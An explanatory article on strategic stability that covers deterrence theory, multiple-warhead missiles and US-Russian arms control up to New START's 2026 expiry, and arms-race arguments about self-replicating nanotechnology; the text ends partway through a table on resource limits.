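# Self-replicating autonomous weapons and first-strike weapons: stability, escalation and arms control

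## What makes a weapon destabilising

A weapon is destabilising if it gives rival states new reasons to attack first or to arm hastily, regardless of how much damage it does when fired. The idea comes from American nuclear strategists of the late 1950s, who worked out that two states could both prefer peace and still go to war because each feared that the other was about to attack.

Critics have since called two otherwise dissimilar groups of weapons destabilising. First-strike weapons mainly add to an arsenal the ability to disarm an opponent before it can respond, and very accurate nuclear missiles are the standard example. Self-replicating systems are weapons, or factories for weapons, that make copies of themselves. States have owned first-strike weapons for more than half a century, and there is a long record of plans, scares and treaties involving them. No army owns a self-replicating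 system, so the case against these systems is based on reasoning, much of it drawn from the nuclear record.

### Deterrence and the second strike

In deterrence by retaliation, a state holds back from attacking because it expects unacceptable damage in return. But the forces behind the threat have to survive long enough to carry it out.

Suppose two states each keep a hundred nuclear bombers on open airfields, and either can destroy the other's cities. Although their forces are equal, whichever state attacks first can destroy the other's bombers on the ground and leave it unable to retaliate. Strategists call an attack on weapons and command systems counterforce. A first strike is a counterforce attack meant to destroy the opponent's ability to retaliate, not merely the first attack of a war. A state has a second-strike capability if enough of its forces would survive a first strike to do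 unacceptable damage in return.

In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1980, first published in 1960), the economist Thomas Schelling compared the unsafe version of this balance to a Western gunfight. The revolver let either man kill the other but did not guarantee that both would die, so the advantage of shooting first made every quarrel worse. If both men were certain to live long enough to shoot back with steady aim, neither would gain much by drawing early. Schelling argued that the nuclear balance is stable only when neither side can destroy the other's ability to strike back. Equal numbers of weapons do not ensure this, since 200 bombers that are safe from attack may be worth as much as 2,000 that each have a one-in-ten chance of surviving.

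Schelling accepted that, by this logic, a submarine that nobody can find, carrying missiles too inaccurate to hit anything but cities, is stabilising. Its owner has no need to fire early, because the submarine is safe from attack, and no reason to fire first, because its missiles cannot hit the other side's forces. Schelling thought Americans should want both sides to have such submarines, since a Soviet leadership that worried about its own exposed missiles would be tempted to use them. Weapons that can destroy missiles and bombers are more worrying, even though they may kill far fewer people. Schelling likened this bleak sort of safety to the old custom of exchanging hostages, with whole populations as the hostages.

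### Two kinds of stability

The physicist Christopher Chyba (2020), in *New Technologies & Strategic Stability*, notes that "stability" has no single uncontested definition. He adopts one with two parts, crisis stability and arms-race stability. A 1985 study by the Office of Technology Assessment, which then advised the US Congress on technical questions, makes the same division. *Autonomous Weapon Systems and Strategic Stability* (Altmann and Sauer, 2017) quotes the study's definitions of both.

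The Office defined crisis stability as the degree to which the make-up of strategic forces might, in a crisis, "reduce incentives to initiate the use of nuclear weapons". A weapon weakens this stability by adding to those incentives, above all the incentive to attack before leaders have had time to gather reliable information and think through their options.

Arms-race stability concerns effects over years rather than hours, and the Office defined it by "the effect of planned deployments on the scope and pace of the arms race". A deployment is destabilising in this sense if it leads the other side to deploy weapons in reply, and that reply provokes a still larger deployment by the first side. Even missile defence could have this effect. The Los Angeles Times' *Congressional Study Raises Questions on 'Star Wars'* reported a congressional study's warning that each side would have a strong incentive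 to build more offensive missiles unless it was convinced that it could not afford to overcome the other's defences.

Arms races and crisis instability worsen each other. Altmann and Sauer point to missiles with several independently aimed warheads, which came out of an arms race and then made crises more dangerous. They also note that fear of a surprise attack pushed states to diversify their forces, for example by building nuclear submarines.

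Whether a weapon is destabilising depends on how it is deployed and who the opponent is, so it can't be judged from the weapon's specifications alone. In Chyba's example, multiple warheads on a missile in a vulnerable silo invite attack because an enemy can hope to destroy many of them with one or two of its own. The same warheads on a submarine that nobody can find don't create that incentive, though they may still make the other side fear an overwhelming attack. American missile defences might stabilise relations with North Korea, which has few long-range missiles, but destabilise relations with China, which could fear that they would intercept whatever missiles survived an American first strike.

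The number of weapons is also a poor guide to stability. In *A Calculus of First-Strike Stability*, three analysts at the RAND Corporation, a think tank that did much of its work for the US Air Force, compared what each superpower would lose by striking first with what it risked by waiting (Kent, DeValk and Thaler, 1988). They found no undue instability in the forces of the time and concluded that cuts alone would do little to improve stability and might reduce it, because the types of weapon and the way states base them matter more than the totals.

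### The reciprocal fear of surprise attack

Schelling explained how mutual fear can lead to an attack in a RAND paper, *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack* (1958), which became a chapter of his later book. It opens with a householder who goes downstairs at night with a gun and meets an armed burglar. Both would prefer that the burglar just leave. But the burglar may think the householder is about to shoot, the householder may think the burglar thinks so, and either may fire in what he believes is self-defence.

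A little arithmetic shows where the weapons come in. Let peace cost a state nothing and let suffering a first strike cost it 100. Striking first costs S, a figure that covers whatever retaliation still arrives. If the state puts the chance of an enemy attack at *p*, waiting has an expected cost of 100 × *p*. Striking first is the cheaper course when

100 × *p* > S, that is, when *p* > S/100.

If both sides have secure retaliatory forces, the attacker suffers almost as badly as the victim and S is 90. A leader must then be more than 90 per cent sure that an attack is coming before striking first makes sense. If a first strike would disarm the opponent, so that only a few missiles come back, S is 20 and the threshold falls to 20 per cent. A leader who puts the chance of an attack at 30 per cent faces an expected loss of 30 from waiting in either case, and so does better to wait when S is 90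 but to strike first when S is 20.

Daniel Ellsberg, then a RAND analyst and later famous for leaking the Pentagon Papers, called this threshold the "critical risk". The general form, which Ellsberg (1960), in *The Crude Analysis of Strategic Choices*, derived, is

critical risk = (value of no war − value of striking first) / (value of no war − value of being struck first).

With values of 0, −S and −100, the threshold reduces to S/100. Ellsberg asked how new weapons change this threshold, and took as an example a plan to put unprotected, slow-reacting American missiles in Europe. Because the missiles would be easy to destroy in a surprise attack, they would do little to weaken a Soviet first strike, but they would add a good deal to an American one. That would make waiting more dangerous for Moscow and striking first more attractive for Washington. Both thresholds would fall, bringing the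 two sides closer to war, even though the plan looked like extra deterrence.

So far each side's estimate of the danger has been a fixed number. Schelling asked what happens when each side's fear depends on the other's. Suppose two rational states are in the world where S is 20. Each has some chance of attacking for reasons unrelated to fear, such as a technical fault or a leader who wants war, and both states know both chances. If the chance is 15 per cent on each side, neither strikes deliberately. Each knows that the other's threshold has not been reached, so fear of the other's fear adds no danger. If one side's chance rises to 21 per cent, the other has reason to attack, the first foresees this, and both attack. Schelling found the same abrupt change in a slightly more complex game. Fully informed players face either no additional danger or certain war, and a state that is unlikely to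 act irrationally may attack because its opponent is likely to.

The gradual spiral can start in two ways. One is nervousness, since a frightened man is more likely to shoot whether or not he decides to. The other is an unreliable warning system, which can draw in even governments that act on calculation. Such a system can miss enemy bombers or mistake seagulls for them, and on a given budget, reducing one error increases the other. A government that grows more afraid of surprise will accept weaker evidence of an attack, and so becomes more likely to "retaliate" when there has been none. Its rival then has more to fear and begins to accept weaker evidence too.

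Suppose each side begins with a 5 per cent chance of attacking by mistake, and adds 0.8 of a percentage point for every point of danger it sees in the other. The danger each side sees then rises from 5 to 9 per cent, then to 12.2 and 14.8, and would level off at 25. In the world of disarming strikes, a deliberate attack becomes the rational choice once the danger passes 20 per cent, before the spiral can level off. With secure retaliation that threshold is 90 per cent, so the spiral stops well below it. Secure forces would probably also weaken the spiral, since a government that can withstand a first strike has less reason to act on a doubtful radar warning. Schelling asked, in *Meteors, Mischief, and War*, for forces that "do not have to go off like a match in a fireworks factory".

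Both sides would be better off if their warning systems were less quick to trigger an attack, but neither can verify that the other has made this change. A government's orders and temperament determine how long it will wait to be sure before firing, and the first visible breach of an agreement to wait longer could be the start of a war. Schelling therefore preferred measures the other side can see. A state can reduce its own capacity for surprise attack, or even pay to improve its rival's warning system if the rival cannot afford to, since both sides benefit.

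The model leaves out a great deal. Nobody can measure S, and no one has ever rehearsed a disarming strike at full scale. The model gives each side only two moves, strike or wait, and counts all diplomacy as waiting. It treats each government as a single decision-maker, though Ellsberg himself listed impulsive decisions and unauthorised acts by subordinates among the ways deterrence might fail. It also includes only two states, although a third armed state gives the other two a reason to keep their alarms sensitive. A low threshold leaves little room for misjudgement, but it does not always lead to war, since a state that thinks an attack very unlikely will wait even when the threshold is 20 per cent, or 5. Ellsberg claimed only that the method could raise useful questions and test other people's answers, and that it was less crude than the unstated models policy-makers used instead.

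### A Cold War with a safe first strike

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), the philosopher Nick Bostrom explores how much surviving the Cold War depended on the weapons themselves by imagining the same people with different weapons.

By the mid-1960s, both superpowers had reasonably secure second-strike forces, which nuclear strategists widely credit with steadying the rivalry. Before then, Bostrom notes, the United States was much more inclined to strike preemptively in a crisis, as its war plans showed. Submarines did the most to change this. The alternatives to submarines all had drawbacks. The United States briefly kept nuclear bombers in the air around the clock, which was very expensive and raised the risk of accidents. Large numbers of hardened silos could protect one side's missiles, but an arsenal that size would threaten the other side with a first strike.

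Bostrom then supposes that ballistic missile submarines had been easy to track, that nuclear weapons had been more fragile, so that one explosion could wreck other warheads over a much wider area, and that missile launches had been very hard to detect, which would have ruled out firing back while the enemy's missiles were still in flight. A second-strike capability might then have been impossible to secure. The side that struck first would have destroyed the other and would have come through relatively unscathed, or at least expected to, since war planners of the time largely ignored the possibility of a nuclear winter. In the terms of the worked example, S would have fallen from about 90 to about 20, and ordinary fear would have been enough to prompt a first strike, even by leaders no more aggressive than the real ones.

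Bostrom calls this a Type-2a vulnerability, a level of technology at which powerful actors can devastate civilisation and have incentives to do so. He defines devastation as anything at least as bad as the death of 15 per cent of the world's people, or a fall in world output of more than half lasting over a decade. The definition assumes a world much like the present one, with limited policing, no reliable way to solve global coordination problems, and the usual spread of human motives. Bostrom contrasts the danger of a safe first strike, which exists even with ordinary governments, with that of a world in which anyone could build a nuclear bomb at home and a few people out of billions would want to use one.

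He adds a variation in which the attacker also gains from aggression. Economic gains from conquest have probably shrunk in modern times, but a new manufacturing or energy technology might make land and raw materials much more valuable again. If the gains outweighed the losses, S would fall below zero, and a state might attack even if it did not fear its rival.

The thought experiment makes it hard to attribute the peace to good sense alone, because the same good sense might have failed in a slightly different physical world. It cannot show how likely any of this is. And whether submarines can stay hidden depends on sensors and computing, which states are still improving.

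### Preemptive and preventive attack

The discussion so far has concerned preemptive attack, in which a state strikes because it thinks the other side is about to. In a preventive attack, the state sees no imminent blow but expects the balance of power to worsen and would rather fight now than later. Israel's strike on Egyptian airfields in June 1967 is the usual example of preemption, although historians argue over how close Egypt was to attacking. Israel's bombing of Iraq's Osirak reactor in 1981 was preventive, since Iraq had no nuclear weapon to use.

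Ellsberg's formula covers both if continued peace is also assigned a loss. Suppose a state expects to be at its rival's mercy in a few years and counts that prospect as a loss of 10. If striking first means a loss of 20, the threshold falls from 20 per cent to about 11. If the loss from peace rises to 20, the threshold reaches zero, and the state has a reason to attack even a rival it does not suspect of planning an attack. When secure retaliation raises the loss from striking first (S) to 90, a loss of 10 from peace lowers the threshold only from 90 per cent to about 89.

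Preemption is therefore mostly a problem of crisis stability, while an arms race can turn into a war through preventive attack. A technology expected to give one side a large and lasting lead can give its rival a motive for preventive attack years before anyone deploys a weapon.

### Autonomy and replication

Autonomy and replication raise different problems, though writers on future weapons often treat them as one. An autonomous weapon, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human action, a definition close to the wording of a 2012 Pentagon directive that Altmann and Sauer quote. The worry about such weapons is largely about speed. If machines react to each other faster than people can check an alarm, they may cause inadvertent escalation, a rise in violence that no leader chose.

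Autonomous weapons already exist, and one example under the Pentagon's definition is Israel's Harpy, a drone dating from the 1990s that loiters over an area, searches for radar signals and dives onto the source. Altmann and Sauer wrote in 2017 that autonomous weapons were not yet operational, but they classed ship and ground defences that shoot down incoming missiles without human help as "automatic", and they acknowledged a considerable grey area between the two categories.

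Replication is about numbers. It comes in two forms, and an argument that holds for one may fail for the other.

A self-replicating weapon makes copies of itself while in use. Its owner releases a small quantity and cannot be sure how many there will eventually be, where they will go, or whether anyone can call them back. Existing examples are contagious pathogens, which multiply in their victims, and computer worms, which copy themselves from machine to machine. Nobody has built a physical machine that does the same.

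In self-replicating production, factories or machines make more of themselves as well as ordinary weapons. The weapons themselves do not replicate, and a person may well decide when to fire them. Self-replication changes the pace of the build-up, which depends on the doubling time, the time the system takes to double in number or output. If two rivals have the same doubling time and one starts three doublings late, it stays at an eighth of the other's capacity for as long as both keep growing at that rate. With ordinary factories, which add a fixed amount each month, the same delay would matter less and less. The prospect of a lasting disadvantage from a short delay gives a state a preventive motive.

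Unlike an epidemic, a factory also stays where its owner built it, at least at first, so inspectors can visit it and bombers can destroy it. Robots already help to assemble other robots in some plants, but no factory yet builds a complete copy of itself, including its computer chips, from raw materials.

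## Multiple-warhead missiles and the treaties that limited them

The standard example of a first-strike weapon is a land-based missile that carries several warheads and can aim each at a different target. After the main rockets burn out, a small powered platform separates from the missile and changes course slightly before releasing each warhead. These warheads are called multiple independently targetable re-entry vehicles, or MIRVs. The United States deployed its first MIRVs in 1970, three to a missile, and the Soviet Union followed in the mid-1970s with missiles that carried up to ten.

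American planners wanted MIRVs partly so that a retaliatory strike could overwhelm the missile defences the Soviet Union was building around Moscow, since an extra warhead costs less than the interceptor needed to stop it. But warheads that are accurate enough can also destroy missiles in their silos.

### Why accuracy matters

A silo is a concrete shaft with a massive lid, and only a very close nuclear explosion will wreck the missile inside. Let *r* be the distance at which the explosion destroys the silo, divided by the typical miss distance (the distance within which half the warheads land). The usual estimate of the chance of destroying the silo is

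1 − 0.5^(*r*²).

If the explosion destroys any silo within 300 metres and half the warheads land within 200 metres of the target, *r* is 1.5 and the chance of destroying the silo is about 80 per cent. If half land within 400 metres instead, the chance drops to about 32 per cent. Improving accuracy is more effective than increasing explosive power, because the destructive radius grows only with the cube root of that power. To get back to 80 per cent without better accuracy, the attacker would need a bomb eight times as powerful.

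Chyba uses multiple warheads combined with growing accuracy as the historical example of a technology that could make an opponent more likely to launch first or to retaliate with less deliberation.

### The exchange calculation

Suppose each side has 1,000 missiles in silos, and each warhead has an 80 per cent chance of destroying the silo it is aimed at. With one warhead per missile, an attacker that fires all its missiles destroys about 800 silos and has none left, while the victim still has about 200 missiles.

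With ten warheads per missile, the attacker can aim two at each silo. A silo then survives only if both warheads fail, which happens 4 per cent of the time (0.2 × 0.2). The attack takes 2,000 warheads, or 200 missiles.

| | One warhead per missile | Ten warheads per missile |
|---|---|---|
| Warheads aimed at each silo | 1 | 2 |
| Missiles the attacker fires | 1,000 | 200 |
| Silos destroyed | 800 | 960 |
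| Missiles left to the attacker | 0 | 800 |
| Missiles left to the victim | 200 | 40 |
| Warheads left to the attacker | 0 | 8,000 |
| Warheads left to the victim | 200 | 400 |

Each missile fired now destroys 4.8 missiles instead of 0.8. The two sides still have equal forces before the war, but whichever fires first gains a large advantage, and each knows that the other can calculate this.

However, the last row of the table shows that the victim's 40 surviving missiles carry 400 warheads, twice as many as survive when each missile carries only one, and enough to destroy any country's major cities. An attacker that cares only about retaliation therefore gains nothing from MIRVs unless it uses some of its remaining missiles to fire more warheads at each silo. Three warheads per silo would use 300 missiles and leave the victim with 8 missiles and 80 warheads. Four would use 400 missiles and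 leave about 16 warheads, so on paper MIRVs do make a disarming strike on silos possible.

In practice the third and fourth warheads would add less than this, since the multiplication is valid only if the warheads fail independently. An error in the guidance system or in the map of the Earth's gravity could make a whole salvo miss in the same direction, and the first explosion over a silo could wreck the warheads arriving behind it.

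The victim could also fire back before the attack was over. Gottemoeller (2021), in *The Standstill Conundrum*, explains that the United States and Russia both keep land-based missiles on high alert, so either could launch them as the first enemy warheads began to land. The attacker would then hit empty silos, though a force ready to fire that quickly is also more exposed to false alarms. The calculation also leaves out submarines. Gottemoeller, who was the chief American negotiator of the New START treaty, describes them as an insurance policy, available to retaliate whatever happens on land. One American submarine now carries 20 missiles with four or five warheads each, so a single surviving submarine could fire 80 to 100 warheads.

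American strategists argued for years over how much the vulnerability of missile silos mattered. In the 1970s Paul Nitze, who had helped negotiate with the Soviet Union, feared that a president who had lost the silos would have only submarine missiles, which were too inaccurate for anything but cities. The president might not use them, because the Soviet Union would still have thousands of warheads and could destroy American cities in return. This argument assumes that Soviet leaders would risk their country on an American president's restraint after an attack that would have killed millions. A commission that President Reagan appointed in 1983, led by the retired general Brent Scowcroft, judged that silos, bombers and submarines had to be assessed together, since an attacker could hardly destroy all of them at once without giving warning. It still recommended a new small missile with a single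 warhead, because it would be a less attractive target.

### What missile defence adds

A defence that is far too weak to stop a first strike may be strong enough to stop the retaliation after one. Suppose a state has 300 interceptors around its cities and, generously, that each is certain to stop one warhead. They would make almost no difference against an opponent's full force of 10,000 warheads. If the state strikes first with two warheads per silo, the opponent might have 400 warheads left for retaliation, and the interceptors would let 100 through. If it strikes with three per silo, the opponent might have 80 left, and the interceptors could stop them all.

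For this reason, in his 2018 lecture notes *Weapons of Mass Destruction and World Politics*, the political scientist Stephen Van Evera classes city defences as half of a first-strike system, even though they look defensive. Interceptors that guard missile silos have the opposite effect because they protect the means of retaliation and leave cities exposed.

### The case for large arsenals, and the reply

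A large arsenal is harder to disarm than a small one because even a nearly perfect strike can leave many warheads. Van Evera calls this the multiplier effect. A strike that destroys 90 per cent of a 20-warhead arsenal leaves 2 warheads, a risk that a reckless leader might accept. A strike that destroys 99 per cent of a 10,000-warhead arsenal leaves 100, which no sane leader would accept. Van Evera concludes that first strikes are least thinkable when arsenals are large, and that the rivalry between India and Pakistan is therefore more dangerous than the American-Soviet one was.

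The reply is that large arsenals make accidents more likely and more harmful, since crews must move, guard and maintain every extra weapon. In January 1968 an American bomber on airborne alert crashed near Thule in Greenland carrying four hydrogen bombs. The conventional explosives in the bombs went off and scattered plutonium over the ice, though there was no nuclear explosion. The Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath*, an analysis from February 2026, warns that putting live nuclear weapons back on American bombers would expose them much more to accidents and terrorist attacks. If a war began by mistake, a larger arsenal would also mean more warheads falling on each side, and the multiplier effect does nothing to prevent that kind of war.

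The multiplier effect is strongest for weapons that the enemy can find. A state that hides its weapons can get the same safety with far fewer of them, as Schelling implied when he compared 200 safe bombers with 2,000 exposed ones. Gottemoeller notes that Britain and France decided long ago to rely on fairly small strategic forces on submarines to retaliate, even against Russia. Building many weapons instead of hiding a few is expensive, but the larger number is useful if concealment fails.

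### The limits of 1972 and the ban that failed

The first strategic arms treaties limited missile defences before they limited MIRVs. In the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of 1972, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed not to build nationwide missile defences. Each could have two sites with 100 interceptors apiece, and in 1974 they cut this to one site. Both governments accepted that their own populations would remain exposed, so that neither would need to fear that the other would strike first and then use its defences to stop the retaliation.

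A companion agreement froze the number of missile launchers on each side but set no limit on warheads. MIRVs were therefore the obvious way to keep expanding, and both countries used them. Henry Kissinger, who had overseen the American side of the talks, said in 1974 that he wished he had thought harder about the consequences of a world with MIRVs.

The two sides took two decades to agree on a remedy. START I, which they signed in 1991, made large cuts but still allowed land-based MIRVs. In January 1993 Presidents George H. W. Bush and Boris Yeltsin signed START II, which would have banned multiple warheads on all land-based intercontinental missiles while allowing them on submarines. The case for the ban follows from the exchange calculation. An attacker who aims two warheads at a silo holding ten will destroy 9.6 on average. If the silo holds one, the attacker uses two warheads to destroy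 an average of 0.96, and each such attack leaves the attacker relatively weaker.

START II never took effect. The US Senate approved it in 1996, but the Russian parliament did not do so until 2000. The treaty's ban on land-based missiles with multiple warheads affected Russia much more than the United States, because Russia kept most of its warheads on large land-based missiles and would have had to build hundreds of new single-warhead ones to reach the number of warheads it was allowed. When the parliament did approve the treaty, it made the ban conditional on the survival of the ABM Treaty. The United States left the ABM Treaty on 13 June 2002 to build defences against states such as North Korea, and the next day Russia declared that it was no longer bound by START II. Russia's position helped it bargain, but it also made strategic sense, because a state that expects its opponent to build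 interceptors has a reason to keep missiles with many warheads.

The United States removed the extra warheads from its silo-based missiles anyway, finishing in 2014. According to the Federation of American Scientists, all 400 of its deployed land-based missiles now carry one warhead each. Russia kept its MIRVs. *Russian nuclear forces, 2026*, a table in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, lists 327 Russian land-based missiles with 1,092 warheads. Forty old missiles that NATO calls SS-18s, with ten warheads each, account for more than a third of those warheads.

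If each warhead has an 80 per cent chance of destroying a silo, as in the example, Russia would have to aim 800 warheads at the 400 American silos and could expect to destroy 384 warheads. The United States could expect to destroy the same number by aiming only 80 warheads at the 40 SS-18 silos.

### New START

New START, which took effect on 5 February 2011, did not revive the ban on land-based MIRVs. It let each side divide its forces as it liked within three limits: 1,550 deployed warheads, 700 deployed missiles and bombers, and 800 launchers and bombers, deployed or not. The third limit was meant to keep either side from holding a large reserve of empty launchers that it could quickly fill.

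Much of the treaty's value came from what each side learned about the other. NPR's *For the first time in decades, the U.S. and Russia have no* (2026) reports that the two governments exchanged more than 25,000 notifications about weapons movements and sent inspectors to each other's missile, bomber and submarine bases.

New START inspections stopped in 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed, according to The Independent's *The last US-Russia nuclear pact expires, prompting fears of a new arms*. In February 2023 President Vladimir Putin suspended Russia's participation in the treaty, citing Western support for Ukraine, but promised to respect its caps. Russia stopped sending data and notifications, and the United States then did the same. For the treaty's last three years, each side checked the other's compliance only with its own intelligence. The US State Department concluded that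 Russia had undertaken no large-scale activity above the limits, but that it might have exceeded the warhead cap by a small number during parts of 2024.

### What has governed the arsenals since February 2026

New START expired on 5 February 2026, leaving US and Russian long-range nuclear forces without a treaty cap for the first time since 1972. A conditional Russian promise has replaced the treaty limits, but the United States has not matched it.

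In September 2025 Putin offered to keep to New START's central limits for another year, without verification, if the United States did the same. President Donald Trump told a reporter that the idea sounded good but never formally replied. The day before the treaty expired, the Russian foreign ministry declared that neither side had any more obligations under it. The next day Trump rejected an extension, calling New START badly negotiated and "grossly violated", and asked for a new treaty.

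The United States and Russia never announced an informal deal to follow New START, although one seemed possible for a few days. In *(Just Like) New START is Over*, the podcast hosts Lewis and Stein (2026) described a reported handshake agreement to do nothing drastic for six months while the two sides talked. But the Federation of American Scientists noted that neither president had approved the arrangement under discussion. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Russia’s Nuclear Weapons*, an April 2026 briefing for the US Congress, Russian officials then stated unilaterally that their country would keep to the central limits for as long as the United States did.

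The United States appears not to have exceeded New START's warhead limit yet. Kommersant's *Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего* (2026), a Russian newspaper report from August, quotes Daryl Kimball of the Arms Control Association, a Washington research group, as saying he knew of no information that American forces had done so. *United States nuclear weapons, 2026* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2026) puts the number of deployed American warheads at about 1,770 in February. That figure is compatible with the limit of 1,550 because New START counted each bomber as one warhead, however many it could carry, and did not cover the short-range bombs in Europe. Defense Daily's *Two Re-Entry Vehicles Featured In Latest Minuteman III Test, AFGSC Says* reports that the US Air Force test-fired a land-based missile with two unarmed warheads in March. The test does not show that the Air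 Force has deployed missiles armed this way, and it had flown similar tests while the treaty was in force.

The European Council on Foreign Relations' *From declaration to feasibility* (November 2026) says that Washington and Moscow still carry out several Cold War measures for reducing nuclear risk. They notify each other before missile launches and run crisis centres around the clock. These measures help prevent misunderstandings but do not limit the number of weapons.

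At a summit in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026, Trump, Putin and the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, promised a "dialogue on reducing nuclear risks", but their statement laid out no steps towards limits (Arms Control Association, *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction*, 2026). The next day the Russian deputy foreign minister, Sergei Ryabkov, said there were no grounds for talking about a formal dialogue on nuclear arms control, either with the United States alone or with China as well (Kommersant, *Рябков*, 2026).

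For now, the main restraint may be practical, because both countries planned their new missiles and submarines around New START's limits and adding warheads takes time. The Federation of American Scientists estimates that the United States has up to 800 nuclear weapons available for its bombers and could load hundreds of them within days or weeks. Its submarines could realistically take another 400 to 500 warheads over many months. Russia could add about 400 warheads to its land-based missiles and 200 to 300 to its submarines. Knox (2026) estimates in *Nuclear Weapons Without Limits*, a report for the Union of Concerned Scientists, that both deployed forces could double within a few years.

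The type of weapon matters as well as the total. About half of the American land-based missiles could carry three warheads each. If they did, two Russian warheads aimed at one of their silos would destroy 2.9 warheads on average instead of about 1, so strengthening American forces this way would also make the silos better targets. Adding warheads to submarines would not have this drawback.

### What made the limits possible

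For half a century these agreements had only two parties, with forces of similar size, so equal ceilings were easy to describe and to defend at home. Three parties are much harder to satisfy. If each of three states demands as many weapons as the other two combined, the demands can be met only if all three have none. American officials now think about Russia and China together. Fox News' *No limits, no inspections* quotes Under Secretary of State Thomas DiNanno in February 2026 as calling a treaty with only one nuclear power "simply inappropriate". Russia says Britain and France should also be covered.

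China has about 600 warheads, against 3,700 in the American stockpile and 4,400 in the Russian, so a freeze would lock in its inferiority. In Shenzhen, Trump told Fox News that when he expressed a wish for restraint, China asked whether the United States would give up 2,000 weapons. China also objects to openness about its arsenal, and better terms might not remove that objection. Portal Obronny's *Kontrola zbrojeń po New START*, a Polish analysis from December 2026, points out that a small force survives partly because its enemies don't know where everything is. Openness reassured the two countries with large arsenals, but it could show an attacker where to strike a small one.

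The European Council on Foreign Relations discusses a lighter option, a voluntary promise by the United States, Russia and China to stay below New START's old limit of 700 deployed missiles and bombers. China could accept this without cutting anything. But a cap on launchers alone would have the same flaw as the 1972 freeze, since each country could still put more warheads on its missiles.

The limits were also easier to verify because silo fields and missile submarines were large and few enough to count. Building either takes years and is hard to hide from satellites. In 1972 the two governments therefore agreed that each would verify compliance with its own satellites and other sensors, without sending inspectors into the other's country. Each promised not to interfere with the other's sensors or use deliberate concealment to impede verification. Mobile missiles were harder to count, and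 START I required each side, on request, to bring some of them into the open for the other's satellites to see.

Warheads are harder to count, because a satellite can't see how many are under a missile's nose cone. Under SALT II, an unratified 1979 treaty, every missile of a type counted as carrying MIRVs if that type had ever been tested with them, since each side could observe the other's flight tests. New START allowed a more exact count, because inspectors visited a base, chose a missile and counted the warheads on it. The State Department's uncertainty about Russia's warhead total in 2024 suggests how much precision was lost without those visits.

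The Federation of American Scientists suggests that future agreements might do without inspectors. Each side would use national or commercial satellites to count the other's missile launchers and bombers, with the other's cooperation. Such a system could verify a limit on launchers much more easily than a ban on MIRVs, but verifying either would still depend on objects that a rival can see. Chyba observes that a country can't develop even a minimally credible missile defence without tests that its rivals will notice, whereas advances in cyber weapons or government-held artificial intelligence may stay hidden until someone uses them.

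## Self-replicating nanotechnology: the original instability argument

The missile treaties benefited from the years it takes to build a silo field or a submarine. In *Engines of Creation* (1986), the American engineer K. Eric Drexler described molecular assemblers, which would remove this delay. These machines, too small to see, would build objects by pressing reactive molecules together in chosen positions. With the right instructions, they could also build more assemblers. Drexler warned that the first state to master the technology could build a decisive military force faster than any state before it, if not literally overnight.

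The speed would come from assemblers copying themselves, because a single assembler would take far too long to make anything large. The chemist Richard Smalley calculated in 2001 that a machine placing a billion atoms a second would need 19 million years to make about 30 grams of material. But Drexler supposed that an assembler of about a billion atoms could place a million atoms a second, and so copy itself in a thousand seconds, or roughly 17 minutes, which is about as fast as some bacteria reproduce. In ten hours, one assembler could double 36 times and become more than 68 billion.

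*Unbounding the Future* (1991), by Drexler, Peterson and Pergamit, imagines how governments might behave as such machines came close to being built. Japan, Europe and the United States are at peace, but each secretly develops assemblers for commercial reasons. Military planners run war games and keep finding ways for the most advanced power to disarm all the others safely. Defences seem possible "in principle, but not in time", and the governments begin a secret arms race, aiming to strike first. The story does not explain why planners would find such moves. As a remedy, Drexler proposed an automated defence that could not be used to attack, which he called an active shield.

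### The value of a head start

Mark Gubrud's *Nanotechnology and International Security* (1997), a conference paper from the University of Maryland, supplied the missing explanation by applying the Cold War concepts of arms-race stability and crisis stability to states with self-replicating factories. In Gubrud's account, an arms race is stable if a rival will match any extra effort and a slight lead makes little difference, but self-replicating production makes a slight lead matter.

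Gubrud assumed that a mature replicator might copy itself in as little as fifteen minutes. A state would first let its replicators multiply until they ran short of material or energy, which might take only hours. The replicators would then build more specialised machinery, which would make the weapons or assemble itself into them. The whole build-up might take as little as a day.

Suppose a state starts with a quantity N of replicators that double every T hours. After *t* hours it has N × 2^(*t*/T). A rival that starts L hours later with the same quantity and the same technology has N × 2^((*t* − L)/T). Dividing one by the other gives

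force ratio = 2^(L/T) = 2^(lead / doubling time).

If forces double every fifteen minutes, a one-hour lead gives an advantage of 2⁴, or 16 to 1. Gubrud pointed out that each generation of delay doubles the disadvantage, and he thought that even a few-to-one advantage might be enough for a successful first strike.

The advantage from a head start depends on the doubling time. If the machines double once a day, an hour's lead gives an advantage of only 3 per cent, and a state needs a four-day lead to reach 16 to 1. If robot factories double once a year, a day's lead gives an advantage of about 0.2 per cent.

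A state with equally good technology can still fall behind, because its rival keeps building while its government notices the build-up and decides what to do. If that takes four hours, the state falls 16 doublings behind and is outnumbered 65,536 to 1. Each government therefore has a reason to start building on suspicion alone. This is Schelling's reciprocal fear of surprise attack, applied to starting production rather than launching missiles.

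Small differences in technology matter too. Suppose two sides start together, but one side's replicators double every 15 minutes and the other's every 16. After ten hours, the faster side has completed 40 doublings and the slower side 37.5, so the faster side has nearly six times as many replicators. Gubrud thought exactly matched technologies were unrealistic, and expected a state that knew it was slower to start early and in secret. Once its rivals found out, that state might feel compelled to use its advantage before losing it.

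Treder (2005), a co-founder of the Center for Responsible Nanotechnology, a small research group, thought in *War, Interdependence, and Nanotechnology* that molecular manufacturing would make it easy to arm in secret. Treder argued that nuclear weapons need large industrial programmes that other states can track, whereas a state with molecular manufacturing could test a new weapon cheaply and then produce it in vast numbers overnight, so no government would know how much force its neighbour might have the following week. Treder conceded that this uncertainty could make governments more cautious, but feared that it would also tempt them to strike before others had armed.

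### The resource ceiling

No build-up can keep doubling for ever. Suppose two states each start with one kilogram of replicators that double every fifteen minutes, but one state starts an hour late. Each has enough material and energy for 30 doublings, which would produce just over a million tonnes.

| Hours since the leader started | Leader (tonnes) | Rival (tonnes) | Force ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
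| 1 | 0.016 | 0.001 | 16 to 1 |
| 4 | 66 | 4 | 16 to 1 |
| 7 | 268,000 | 17,000 | 16 to 1 |
| 7.5 | 1,074,000 | 67,000 | 16 to 1 |
| 8 | 1,074,000 | 268,000 | 4 to 1 |
| 8.5 | 1,074,000 | 1,074,000 | 1 to 1 |

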